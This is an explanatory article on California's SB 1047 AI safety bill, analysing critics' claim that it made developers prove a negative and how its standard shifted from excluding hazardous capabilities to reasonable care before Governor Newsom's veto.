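# "Proving a negative": the objection to making AI developers show their models are safe

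## What the California bill first asked developers to show

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Critics objected that it required developers to prove a negative by showing that nobody could ever use a general-purpose model to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that it required only reasonable precautions.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California, sponsored it from outside the legislature. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described the new duties as "basic precautions", such as safety testing before release and protection against hackers. The Senate passed the bill in May.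 After further amendments, the Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate passed it again on 29 August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

The bill's wording changed several times. The objection developed in response to the early versions, the one Wiener introduced in February and his amended version of 20 March.

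### Which models and which harms

The February text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied only to "covered models", which included any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total roughly measures the computing used to train a model. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models to date had probably used about 10^25 operations, according to the committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 2 April. That is a tenth of the threshold, so on his estimate no existing model met the computing test. His office put the cost of a training run above the threshold at more than $100 million.

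Under the February text, a model also qualified if it was likely to match such a system on the benchmarks that researchers commonly use to grade leading models, or if it had "similar general capability" but fell short on one particular benchmark. The March amendments tied this alternative to computing power, so that a model qualified if its training run was large enough that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the comparison stayed fixed at 2024, smaller runs would have come under the bill as training methods improved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

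The early texts listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

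A model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to help cause one of these harms, and if causing that harm would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. Repeating what any chemistry textbook contains would therefore not have given a model a hazardous capability, however alarming the subject. But because the comparison was with having no covered model at all, a developer could not, on the plain wording, have excused its own model by pointing out that a rival's covered model was just as useful to an attacker.

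Even the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the committee that the $500 million threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing" and recommended dropping the figure. A laboratory test can show that a model finds and exploits a flaw in a piece of software, but converting that result into an estimate of damage to a power grid is much harder.

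### "Reasonably exclude the possibility"

Under the bill, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" about a covered model only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one. The dispute centres on the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility". The developer also had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that someone might make to the model after training. It made the determination itself, without a regulator's approval.

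Excluding a possibility is a demanding requirement, and the word "reasonably" weakens it by an amount the bill did not specify. The committee noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but said its use in so many of the bill's definitions raised concern about how people would interpret them.

The words about coming close extended the finding to models that nearly had a dangerous capability. Suppose specialists consider a model dangerous once it can guide an untrained person through every stage of making a pathogen. A model that could do this for all but one stage would lack the capability but still fail the test. The bill also required a "reasonable margin for safety", presumably to allow for measurement error, but set no number for it.

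The qualifier about later modification was probably the most demanding. The definition of a "posttraining modification" covered further training, access to new tools or data, combination with other software, and the removal of safeguards. A capability also counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had deliberately fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out. A developer therefore could not have based the determination on its model's refusal of dangerous requests, since someone might remove that safeguard.

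### One developer's path through the March text

This example assumes that a company is planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in late March 2024, and that the bill is already law in the form it had then. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has almost the same text and marks the few edits made since.

Before training began, the company would have had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination, incorporating all "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance, industry best practice and the work of standards bodies. There was one shortcut. The company could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another model that already had a determination. This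 would have helped a developer using a great deal of computing on a mediocre or narrow system, but not a company trying to build the most capable model in the world.

If the company can make the determination, it files a certificate with the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created inside the state's Department of Technology. The certificate states the basis for the determination. The company may then train and release the model without meeting the bill's main safety duties. It still has a few obligations, such as reporting certain safety incidents within 72 hours and publishing a price schedule if it sells access.

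If the company cannot make the determination, it may still train the model, but it must prepare first. It must secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as those governments employ. It must be able to shut down the model and its copies and derivatives promptly. It must implement all the covered guidance, whereas to make the determination it only had to take that guidance into account. It must also write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of carrying it out, give the Division a copy and review the protocol every year.

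The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harms from such a capability. The company could therefore rely on safeguards in the protocol, but not in the determination. The protocol also had to name the tests and results that would be enough to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which was the determination's stricter standard. Even a company that could not expect to make the determination would therefore have had to write down what evidence would justify one. It would also have had to explain how the tests dealt with fine-tuning by outside experts and with the margin for safety, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests.

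The company then trains the model. After training, it must test the model's capabilities under its protocol and see whether it can now make the determination. If it can, it sends the Division its reasons, methods and test results, and the main duties no longer apply.

If the tests came out badly or were inconclusive, the company could still release the model. It first had to put in place "reasonable safeguards" to prevent people from using any hazardous capability to cause a critical harm, or from building a derivative model for that purpose. It also had to place reasonable requirements on other developers who adapted the model and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model and the user responsible. Each year after that, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance in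 a certificate that described the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have and assessed the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient.

### An exemption, with a separate bar on unreasonable risk

A positive safety determination exempted a developer from duties under the bill, but was not required for training or release. A coalition of industry associations had read the March text as forbidding training until a developer made the determination. The committee corrected this reading in its analysis, explaining that the bill required a developer to determine whether it could make the finding and set out what to do if it could not. The committee added that most developers would probably be unable to make it before training. A company at the frontier would therefore ordinarily take the precautions first, and might qualify for the exemption later through testing.

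The bill did contain outright prohibitions, but they were worded differently. A developer without a determination could not put its model to commercial, public or widespread use if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use the hazardous capabilities of the model, or of a derivative, to cause a critical harm. A parallel clause barred the developer from starting training if such a risk remained, and that clause also covered the risk that the model itself might cause the harm.

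These clauses were easier to meet than the determination. To get the exemption, a developer had to be able to rule out a capability, so unresolved doubt counted against the developer. The release clause allowed some risk to remain, provided it was not unreasonable. A company could have released a model that it knew had a hazardous capability if its safeguards reduced the risk far enough. The text did not define how far was enough, and this mattered a great deal for developers planning to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can alter).

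### Perjury and honest mistakes

In March, only one operative provision contained the words "under penalty of perjury". It covered the certificate that a developer filed after making the determination before training. The certificate after training and the annual one were plain certifications of compliance. The committee suggested harmonising the certificates, and the 16 April amendments to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) added the perjury wording to the other two. The same amendments made the pre-training assessment optional and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption".

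Perjury is the crime of swearing to something one knows to be false, so signatories risked prosecution only if they lied in the certificate. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and early critic, interpreted the February text more harshly in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He took it to mean that any signatory who turned out to be wrong would be a felon.

The February text had no provision for honest mistakes, but the March version added one. A developer that made a "good faith error" about a determination counted as compliant with the pre-training rules if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. Say the imaginary company certified in April, finished training on 1 September and discovered in its own tests on 15 September that the model was more capable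 than forecast. It would have stayed within the law if it reported the error by 1 October and suspended the model.

A later discovery would have been harder to deal with. If outside researchers had fine-tuned the model in January and drawn out a capability that the company's tests had missed, the 30 days would have run out long before. The outcome would then have depended on whether the company's determination was "unreasonable", because an unreasonable determination did not relieve a developer of its obligations. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had failed to take account of reasonably foreseeable risks, or of foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A risk or weakness counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, by the US AI Safety Institute or the Division, or by a testing body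 that either of those two agencies cited.

A company covered by that rule would have breached every duty it had skipped. The attorney general could then have sued for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. A court could also have ordered the company to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If nobody had identified the problem before release, the determination would presumably have stood, but the March text had no express rule for a reasonable mistake discovered after release.

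## The objection: who made it and what it claims

Logic allows negatives to be proved, although people often say that nobody can prove one. For example, no prime number lies between 24 and 28, because 25 is divisible by 5, 26 by 2 and 27 by 3. An airline can prove that a passenger did not board a flight by checking everyone who did. Both claims are bounded, meaning that somebody can check every case on a finite list. Mathematicians also prove negatives about infinitely many cases when one argument covers them all. For instance, no even number above 2 is prime, because every one of them is divisible by 2.

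The claim "Nobody can ever use this model to cause a catastrophe" is much harder to establish. It covers every user, every instruction, every tool that someone might connect to the model and every later change to it, with no end date. A thousand failed attacks would not prove it, because the next one might succeed and refute it. Testers also cannot try every prompt. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible prompts only 20 tokens long. A proof would need a general argument, based on how the model works, that no input could produce the dangerous result. In 2024 nobody had such an argument for a large language model.

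The objection predates SB 1047. In a 2023 exchange about the burden of proof (the duty to establish a disputed claim or lose the dispute) on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, one commenter said that requiring literal proof would ban AI development. Jessica Taylor, a critic of SB 1047, made a similar argument in 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the blogger Scott Alexander agreed with her about the literal meaning of "prove". He then relayed the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's answer that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which Alexander took to mean that a developer had "jumped through the right number of hoops".

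In their own documents, the critics mostly write about what developers would have to "guarantee", "certify" or "ensure", which they call impossible. But they did not invent the talk of proof. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quoted with approval the principles of TechEquity, an advocacy group, one of which places the burden of proof on developers to "demonstrate that their tools do not create harm".

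Critics complained about when a developer had to reach its safety finding, how many uses the finding covered, who was responsible for changes other people made, and whether a mistake was a crime. The bill's text supports some of these complaints much better than others.

### Certifying a model before it exists

A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". The coalition argued that a developer could not train a model until it had made a positive safety determination, but could not support that determination without testing the trained model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee corrected this misreading in its April analysis, noting that a developer could train a model without the determination.

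The correction had little effect. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) still wrote that developers would have to make the determination before training. It repeated this on 9 August (CalChamber, 2024), months after the April amendments had renamed the determination and weeks after the June amendments had abolished it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a similar mistake in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, writing that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Only a developer that wanted the exemption had to affirm this.

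Dean Ball made a better version of the argument on Hyperdimensional in the week Wiener introduced the bill. He accepted that developers can forecast a model's scores on coarse benchmarks before they train it, but wrote that they cannot forecast every specific ability, because models often turn out to have abilities nobody expected. A determination made before training would therefore have been a prediction about a system nobody had examined, and the broad scores that developers predict best provide little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

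The Assembly committee's staff went further than their Senate colleagues. They found it confusing that the bill called for an assessment of a model "before it exists", and quoted CalChamber's catch-22 passage to explain why developers were in an impossible position. However, the April amendments had already weakened CalChamber's argument by making the early assessment optional. The staff proposed dropping the exemption, partly because of this confusion and partly because the bill was based on the assumption that all models above the threshold were risky, so excusing some made little sense. CalChamber is unlikely to have wanted this outcome, because the certificate it called impossible had been the only way out of the bill's main duties.

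The catch-22 objection was therefore wrong from the start about what the law required, but it was a fair criticism of the exemption, which a frontier AI company had almost no chance of obtaining before training.

### Every possible use

Critics most often objected that a general-purpose tool has too many uses for anyone to vouch for them all. Ball's example was a phishing email. A hacker with poor English tells a language model that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link and fakes the sender's address. Ball tried this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and it produced the email. Nothing in the request shows that it is an attack, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to refuse this one. The damage also depends on how well the plant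 has protected itself, which the model's developer cannot know.

Several critics compared AI models with older products. Ball asked whether Apple could guarantee that nobody would use a MacBook, particularly one it had not yet built, to cause substantial harm. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, used web browsers, calculators and word processors as his examples in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, comments he sent to the bill's authors in April. After the Senate vote in May, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng used electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He argued that a motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that a law holding its manufacturer liable for every harmful use would deprive society of the blenders and dialysis machines too. Ng thought it "practically impossible" for a model's builder to ensure that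 nobody would use it to do the kind of damage the bill described.

In June a coalition of organisations and individuals made the most absolute version of the objection. According to R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, the limited duty exemption would require developers to "guarantee", even before training began, that nobody could misuse their models for various harmful purposes.

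Wiener had already replied to this line of criticism on 20 May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that developers would have to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" the risk of catastrophe. He agreed with his critics that reducing the risk to zero "would be impossible". He also wrote that the bill addressed marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as Google, which will already explain how to make a bomb. He was concerned about a model that could design a novel biological weapon and plan how to deploy it undetected.

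Ball's email is easier to answer than he allowed, because the bill counted only marginal risk, meaning the help that a covered model added. Ball himself thought that GPT-4 might fall below the threshold for coverage. If it did, his demonstration showed that hackers could already get such emails from a model outside the bill, and a larger model that wrote them equally well would add nothing. His point about the plant's defences is harder to answer, and is one reason the $500 million threshold was so difficult to test for.

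The MacBook comparison is a sound objection to the bill's definition of hazardous capability, but not to the rest of the bill. Cybercrime is much harder without a computer, so a computer maker subject to a similar definition could never have ruled out a hazardous capability. Under the bill, though, a developer that could not rule one out could still release its model with safeguards. Ng's imaginary law about motors was stricter than the bill in another way, because it made the manufacturer liable whenever anyone misused the product. Wiener wrote that he had rejected automatic liability. The attorney general could seek damages for a catastrophe only if the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions.

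Ng's second argument, which he credited to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was that safety is a property of applications, not models. Examining a motor, for example, can't show whether the blender it powers is safe. If the same is true of AI, testing a model alone could never show that it is safe. The argument fits phishing well, since the same email can do great harm at one plant and none at another. It is weaker if a model could lead an untrained person through making a pathogen, because the model would supply the expertise that person lacked wherever it ran.

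Wiener's letter also made the bill sound easier to satisfy than it was. He told developers that they were "in the clear" if they tested a model and it showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities. But the version the Assembly committee considered a month later still exempted only developers who could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. A clean test result supports that conclusion, but a developer would also have needed reason to believe that the tests would have found the capability if it were there.

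By August the exemption was gone, but critics still said the bill required developers to foresee everything. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (2024) that no developer could predict every possible use of a model, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs". She was right about prediction, but the bill did not require it, and few budding coders could afford the $100 million training runs it covered. The campaign for the bill gave a group of House Democrats much the same answer in *Setting the Record Straight* (2024). It agreed that nobody could foresee every harm and said this was why the bill required only reasonable care.

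Researchers at the California Institute of Technology wrote in a letter that the confidence required by California's AI safety bill was "virtually impossible" to reach. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) defended the bill against several such claims but agreed that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use. However, when the letter came out, the bill required "reasonable assurance", and its text stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

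The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to that definition in a letter to Wiener of 2 August. It complained that the bill ruled out certainty as the standard but gave no guidance on how much less would be enough. This differs from the complaint that proving safety is impossible, and by that summer it was the more accurate of the two, because a developer could not know in advance how much testing a court would accept.

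### Models that other people change

Developers also objected to answering for what others did with their models. CalChamber told the Assembly committee that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, not with a developer who could not foresee or block every harmful use. The problem is most serious for developers who release a model's weights, because they cannot supervise the copies. Ng pointed out that there was no known defence against people who fine-tune an open model to remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. He wrote that attackers could also get harmful answers out of closed models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around the safeguards. Brookings put the cost of stripping the safeguards from the leading open models of the time at less than $2.50, and the time needed at 45 minutes.

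The bill's text supported this complaint better than any of the others. From its first version, the bill required a developer seeking the exemption to account for later modifications to its model. Brookings was critical of the bill's opponents, but it still counted among the "real problems" a gap in the 16 May version that let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it.

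The Assembly committee's amendments would make whoever fine-tuned a model responsible for it once they had used 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that limit, the original developer would remain responsible. Since a covered model took at least 10^26 operations to train, the original developer could have to answer for fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing as the model's own training. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across such a wide range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible."

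They supported their doubt with a rough comparison. According to leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The staff put this at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. An allowance of 30 percent would be about four trillion tokens, roughly 20 million times the amount of fine-tuning data that starts to change a model's behaviour.

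The comparison shows that it takes little fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour, but the change does not necessarily give the model a new dangerous ability. A few hundred examples might stop a model from refusing requests, but they would not teach it virology. A developer can prepare for the loss of refusals by testing the model without them, and the bill's rule about fine-tuning by outside experts suggested tests of that kind. But someone who trained the model on trillions more tokens could teach it things that its original developer never included, and no test of the original would reveal them. The staff's answer was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the thresholds from 2027 as evidence came in, so the problem would remain until then.

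In his May letter, Wiener answered only part of this. He wrote that developers had to be able to shut a model down only while it was in their possession, so publishing the weights would not break the law. He was also considering changes to the definition of a derivative model. But a developer that found a hazardous capability still had to install reasonable safeguards, and anyone can remove those from an open model. Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury decided that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless, but added that existing negligence law might lead to the same result.

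The critics had some support in the text for their objections to the shutdown duty. Li warned that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, and Andreessen Horowitz read the clause as applying to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it. The June wording limited the duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but set no such limit for covered models themselves. Brookings judged the passage ambiguous, and the Legislature extended the limit to covered models in August. The law professor Mark Lemley nevertheless listed the off switch among the industry's worries in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview published while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. He said it was essentially impossible for open-source companies to track the changes others make and to be sure that the switch still works.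 By then the bill no longer required them to shut down copies outside their control, though the difficulty of tracking changes remained.

### Prison for being wrong

When Ball claimed that an error would be a felony, he cautioned that he is not a lawyer and might have the legal details wrong. Others repeated the idea without that caveat. Brookings reported that Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, promoted the claim that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Another critic wrote of prison for "thoughtcrime".

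Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, and Wiener wrote in May that courts do not convict people of it for honest mistakes. Alexander, a doctor, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he routinely signs forms under penalty of perjury and does not go to prison when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Ball's reading was therefore mistaken even for the February text, which did not yet have a clause on good-faith errors.

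Andreessen Horowitz's letter contained a more careful objection, about what executives would have to swear to. The firm conceded that perjury requires wilfulness and knowledge of the facts. But by then the annual certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the protocol would fail. These are judgements about events that have never happened. The firm feared that an executive who left out a dire but unlikely outcome could be prosecuted. It predicted that lawyers would tell clients to list every conceivable risk, and that regulators would then receive long documents with little information. It cited research on financial disclosures which found that, past a certain point, analysts made worse decisions as companies disclosed more.

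An executive who left out a risk because they sincerely thought it negligible would not have lied. But if an engineer had warned of the risk in a memo that the executive had read, a prosecutor could argue that the omission was deliberate, and the executive would have to explain why they had found the warning unconvincing. Brookings acknowledged the concern that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision aggressively, but noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them, because intent is hard to prove. The threat of prosecution would probably have led to longer certificates more often than to prison sentences.

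## How the standard moved from excluding danger to reasonable care

Legislators replaced the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" in early June 2024, then replaced the new wording in August. Between those changes, they abolished the exemption that the original phrase applied to. Abolishing it did more to address the complaint about proving a negative than either change of wording. The dates below come from the amendment history that the California Legislature printed at the head of the final bill, except for the date in the last row, which is when the sponsors announced the change.

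| Date (2024) | Standard | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 20 March | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | The positive safety determination, which freed a developer from most duties |
| 16 April | The same | The same finding, renamed the limited duty exemption and made optional |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability and will not come close to one | The limited duty exemption |
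| 20 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | The safety and security protocol for every covered model; no exemption |
| 15 August | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The protocol, testing and safeguards for every covered model |

The California Legislature first stated in its 5 June text that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean high but not absolute confidence that a company's accounts contain no serious misstatement. The amendment lowered the standard for the exemption to the one that already applied to the safety and security protocol.

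If a developer's experts think it 97 percent likely that a model lacks a hazardous capability, the developer has not excluded the possibility that it has one, unless a court accepts that a 3 percent chance is small enough to ignore. The developer might still be able to give reasonable assurance. But the bill set no percentage, and a court could have thought 3 percent far too high for a weapon that might kill thousands.

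### The end of the exemption

The new test for the exemption lasted fifteen days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) found the exemption confusing and thought no model of this size should be exempt from the main duties, so it removed the exemption in amendments that entered the text on 20 June. The amended bill would have required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol before training and assess the model's risks before using or releasing it.

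The committee also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and based the duties on "unreasonable risk" instead. Risk depends on safeguards and who has access, as well as what a model can do. A company whose model could help design a pathogen could therefore have met the new test if it kept the weights secure, screened its users and blocked dangerous requests well enough.

Some of the June changes made the bill stricter. Earlier versions required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee worried that this might only require them to try. The new text prohibited releasing such a model, and from 2028 it required a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. But the committee also loosened the bill by removing a clause that would have stopped a developer from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

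The committee also narrowed the rule about marginal risk. The staff pointed out that the old rule might not have covered a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The June text excluded only harms from publicly accessible information. In August legislators limited the exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so the bill would still have covered a model that assembled a weapon recipe from obscure virology papers.

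One supporter of the bill objected that ending the exemption would raise the cost of compliance without making anyone safer. Models just above the threshold would probably be harmless, and under the old rules their developers could have tested them, claimed the exemption and avoided the main duties. A company building a model weaker than one already exempt could have claimed the exemption before training. The objection is fair for companies behind the frontier, which would now have had to maintain a full protocol and pay for audits. It is weaker for the leading companies, which could still have argued in their protocols that a model was too limited to be dangerous, using much the same evidence they would have needed for the exemption.

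### What Anthropic asked for and what changed in August

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for many of the changes that followed. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood. It objected that the state could sue over a protocol that failed to give reasonable assurance even if nobody had come to harm. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and said its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

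Anthropic proposed that each company write and publish its own protocol. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no protocol, ignored its protocol or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent. If defects in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. A court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

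The letter also addressed the comparison with computers that critics had been making since February. Anthropic agreed that no court should blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, because the maker could not realistically have prevented it. But developers can train an AI model to avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic concluded that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This is a good argument for a duty of care, but not for a duty to guarantee the result, since such training can fail.

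Calvin listed the resulting changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He explained that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody could foresee every potential harm.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The final text of the California Legislature listed four considerations for a court:

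- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

The bill made all four considerations, including the comparison with other developers, "relevant but not conclusive", so a careless industry could not set its own standard. Negligence law has also long allowed courts to find a whole industry's usual practice negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied them at the time.

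Legislators also removed the penalty of perjury. The annual certificate became a "statement of compliance", subject to the existing law on false documents. Executives would still have had to assess the size of catastrophes that had never happened, a requirement Andreessen Horowitz had complained about, but the bill no longer created a new crime for lying about them.

Civil penalties would now apply only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, so $10 million for a $100 million run. The final text let the attorney general seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) without meeting the condition on penalties, although Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable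 injury. Brookings called the condition the most significant amendment and thought it greatly weakened the bill, but overstated the restriction in saying that the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

The June text required developers to identify specific tests before training. Anthropic called this impractical because a training run can last months and companies keep changing their tests. Under the final text, a developer would describe its testing procedure before training, then record the actual tests and results before release, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. This change largely answered the complaint about certifying a model before it exists.

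The amendments did less to settle who was responsible for models that other people had changed. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the bill. But the final wording also counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for a few dollars to remove its refusals, which may have been a drafting mistake. The original developer would still have had to explain how its testing addressed fine-tuning.

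On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's proposed version. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". The Legislature had abolished the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic wanted, but a state agency could now issue binding rules for auditors. Those auditors would check compliance with every duty in the bill, including reasonable care. The company feared that audits and injunctions might restore some of the pre-harm enforcement it had opposed, but it judged the burden manageable for companies like itself if the state showed restraint.

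### Who would have had to prove what

In a California civil case, the party bringing a claim must ordinarily show that the facts it depends on are more likely true than not. The final bill did not reverse this burden for lawsuits by the attorney general against developers.

The exemption had worked differently. Courts generally expect anyone who claims an exemption from a statute to show that it applies. If the attorney general had sued a company under the March text for skipping the main duties, the company would probably have had to show that it had reasonably excluded a hazardous capability. It would have been proving a negative, but only to a standard of reasonableness, and only because it had chosen to claim the exemption. The text no longer included the exemption after 20 June.

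The remaining difference between assurance and care is clearest when tests are inconclusive. Suppose a company hires qualified virologists, uses the best published methods and still cannot tell whether its model would give real help to someone making a pathogen. The June text required the protocol to identify tests sufficient to provide reasonable assurance. If no such tests existed, the attorney general could have argued that the protocol was inadequate, however hard the company had tried. Under the August text, a court would have examined the company's conduct, including whether a careful developer would have tested further, added safeguards or delayed the release. Inconclusive results alone would not have breached the duty, but releasing the model with weak safeguards despite them might have.

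Under a literal reading, even a careful company could have violated the final bill. One clause prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exception for a developer that had looked for the risk and missed it. But the state's attorney general, not the developer, would have had to prove that the risk existed and was unreasonable. That would also have been hard to prove about a catastrophe that had not happened.

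A duty to document precautions is easier to meet than a duty to prove safety. A company can keep perfect records of tests that show its model is dangerous, but to prove safety it needs records that show the model is safe. An inspector can also check records without deciding whether the model is safe. The final bill required documentation and made it evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care, since all four considerations on care concerned the protocol or the developer's work on risk. A company with thin records would have had a weak case in court, although the burden of proof would formally have stayed with the state.

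Brookings concluded that the move to reasonable care probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". Reasonable assurance likely demanded more confidence, but courts had far less experience with it than with reasonable care, which has centuries of precedent. The gain in certainty was limited because, although judges could use those precedents to approach the question, no court had yet decided what care the developer of a frontier model must take. Brookings also noted that AI developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, so the bill largely spelled out an existing duty.

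### The objection after August, and the veto

Critics kept making the objection after the standard had changed. In a letter asking for a veto, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups, including R Street Institute and the Chamber of Progress, wrote that developers would have to "provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm". The phrase fits the old standard better than the new one, because it makes reasonable care sound like an assurance that no harm will occur. A developer can take reasonable care and still fail to prevent harm.

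The groups supported their point with a letter from eight members of California's congressional delegation that called it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". The letter is dated 15 August, the day Calvin's overview gives for the amendments, so the members may have been writing about the earlier text. The final bill required developers to assess risks, not to certify an outcome. Changing the standard from assurance to care could not have met the coalition's main objection, because the coalition wanted the state to punish people who misuse models and to leave model development alone.

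In his veto message, Governor Newsom (2024) did not rely on the objection or mention proof, certainty or reasonable care. He criticised the bill for covering models based on their cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for applying "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

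Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and criticised the bill for lacking an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. This differed from the critics' complaint that developers could not produce enough evidence of safety, because Newsom was faulting legislators for not producing enough evidence about the danger.

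### Laws since the veto

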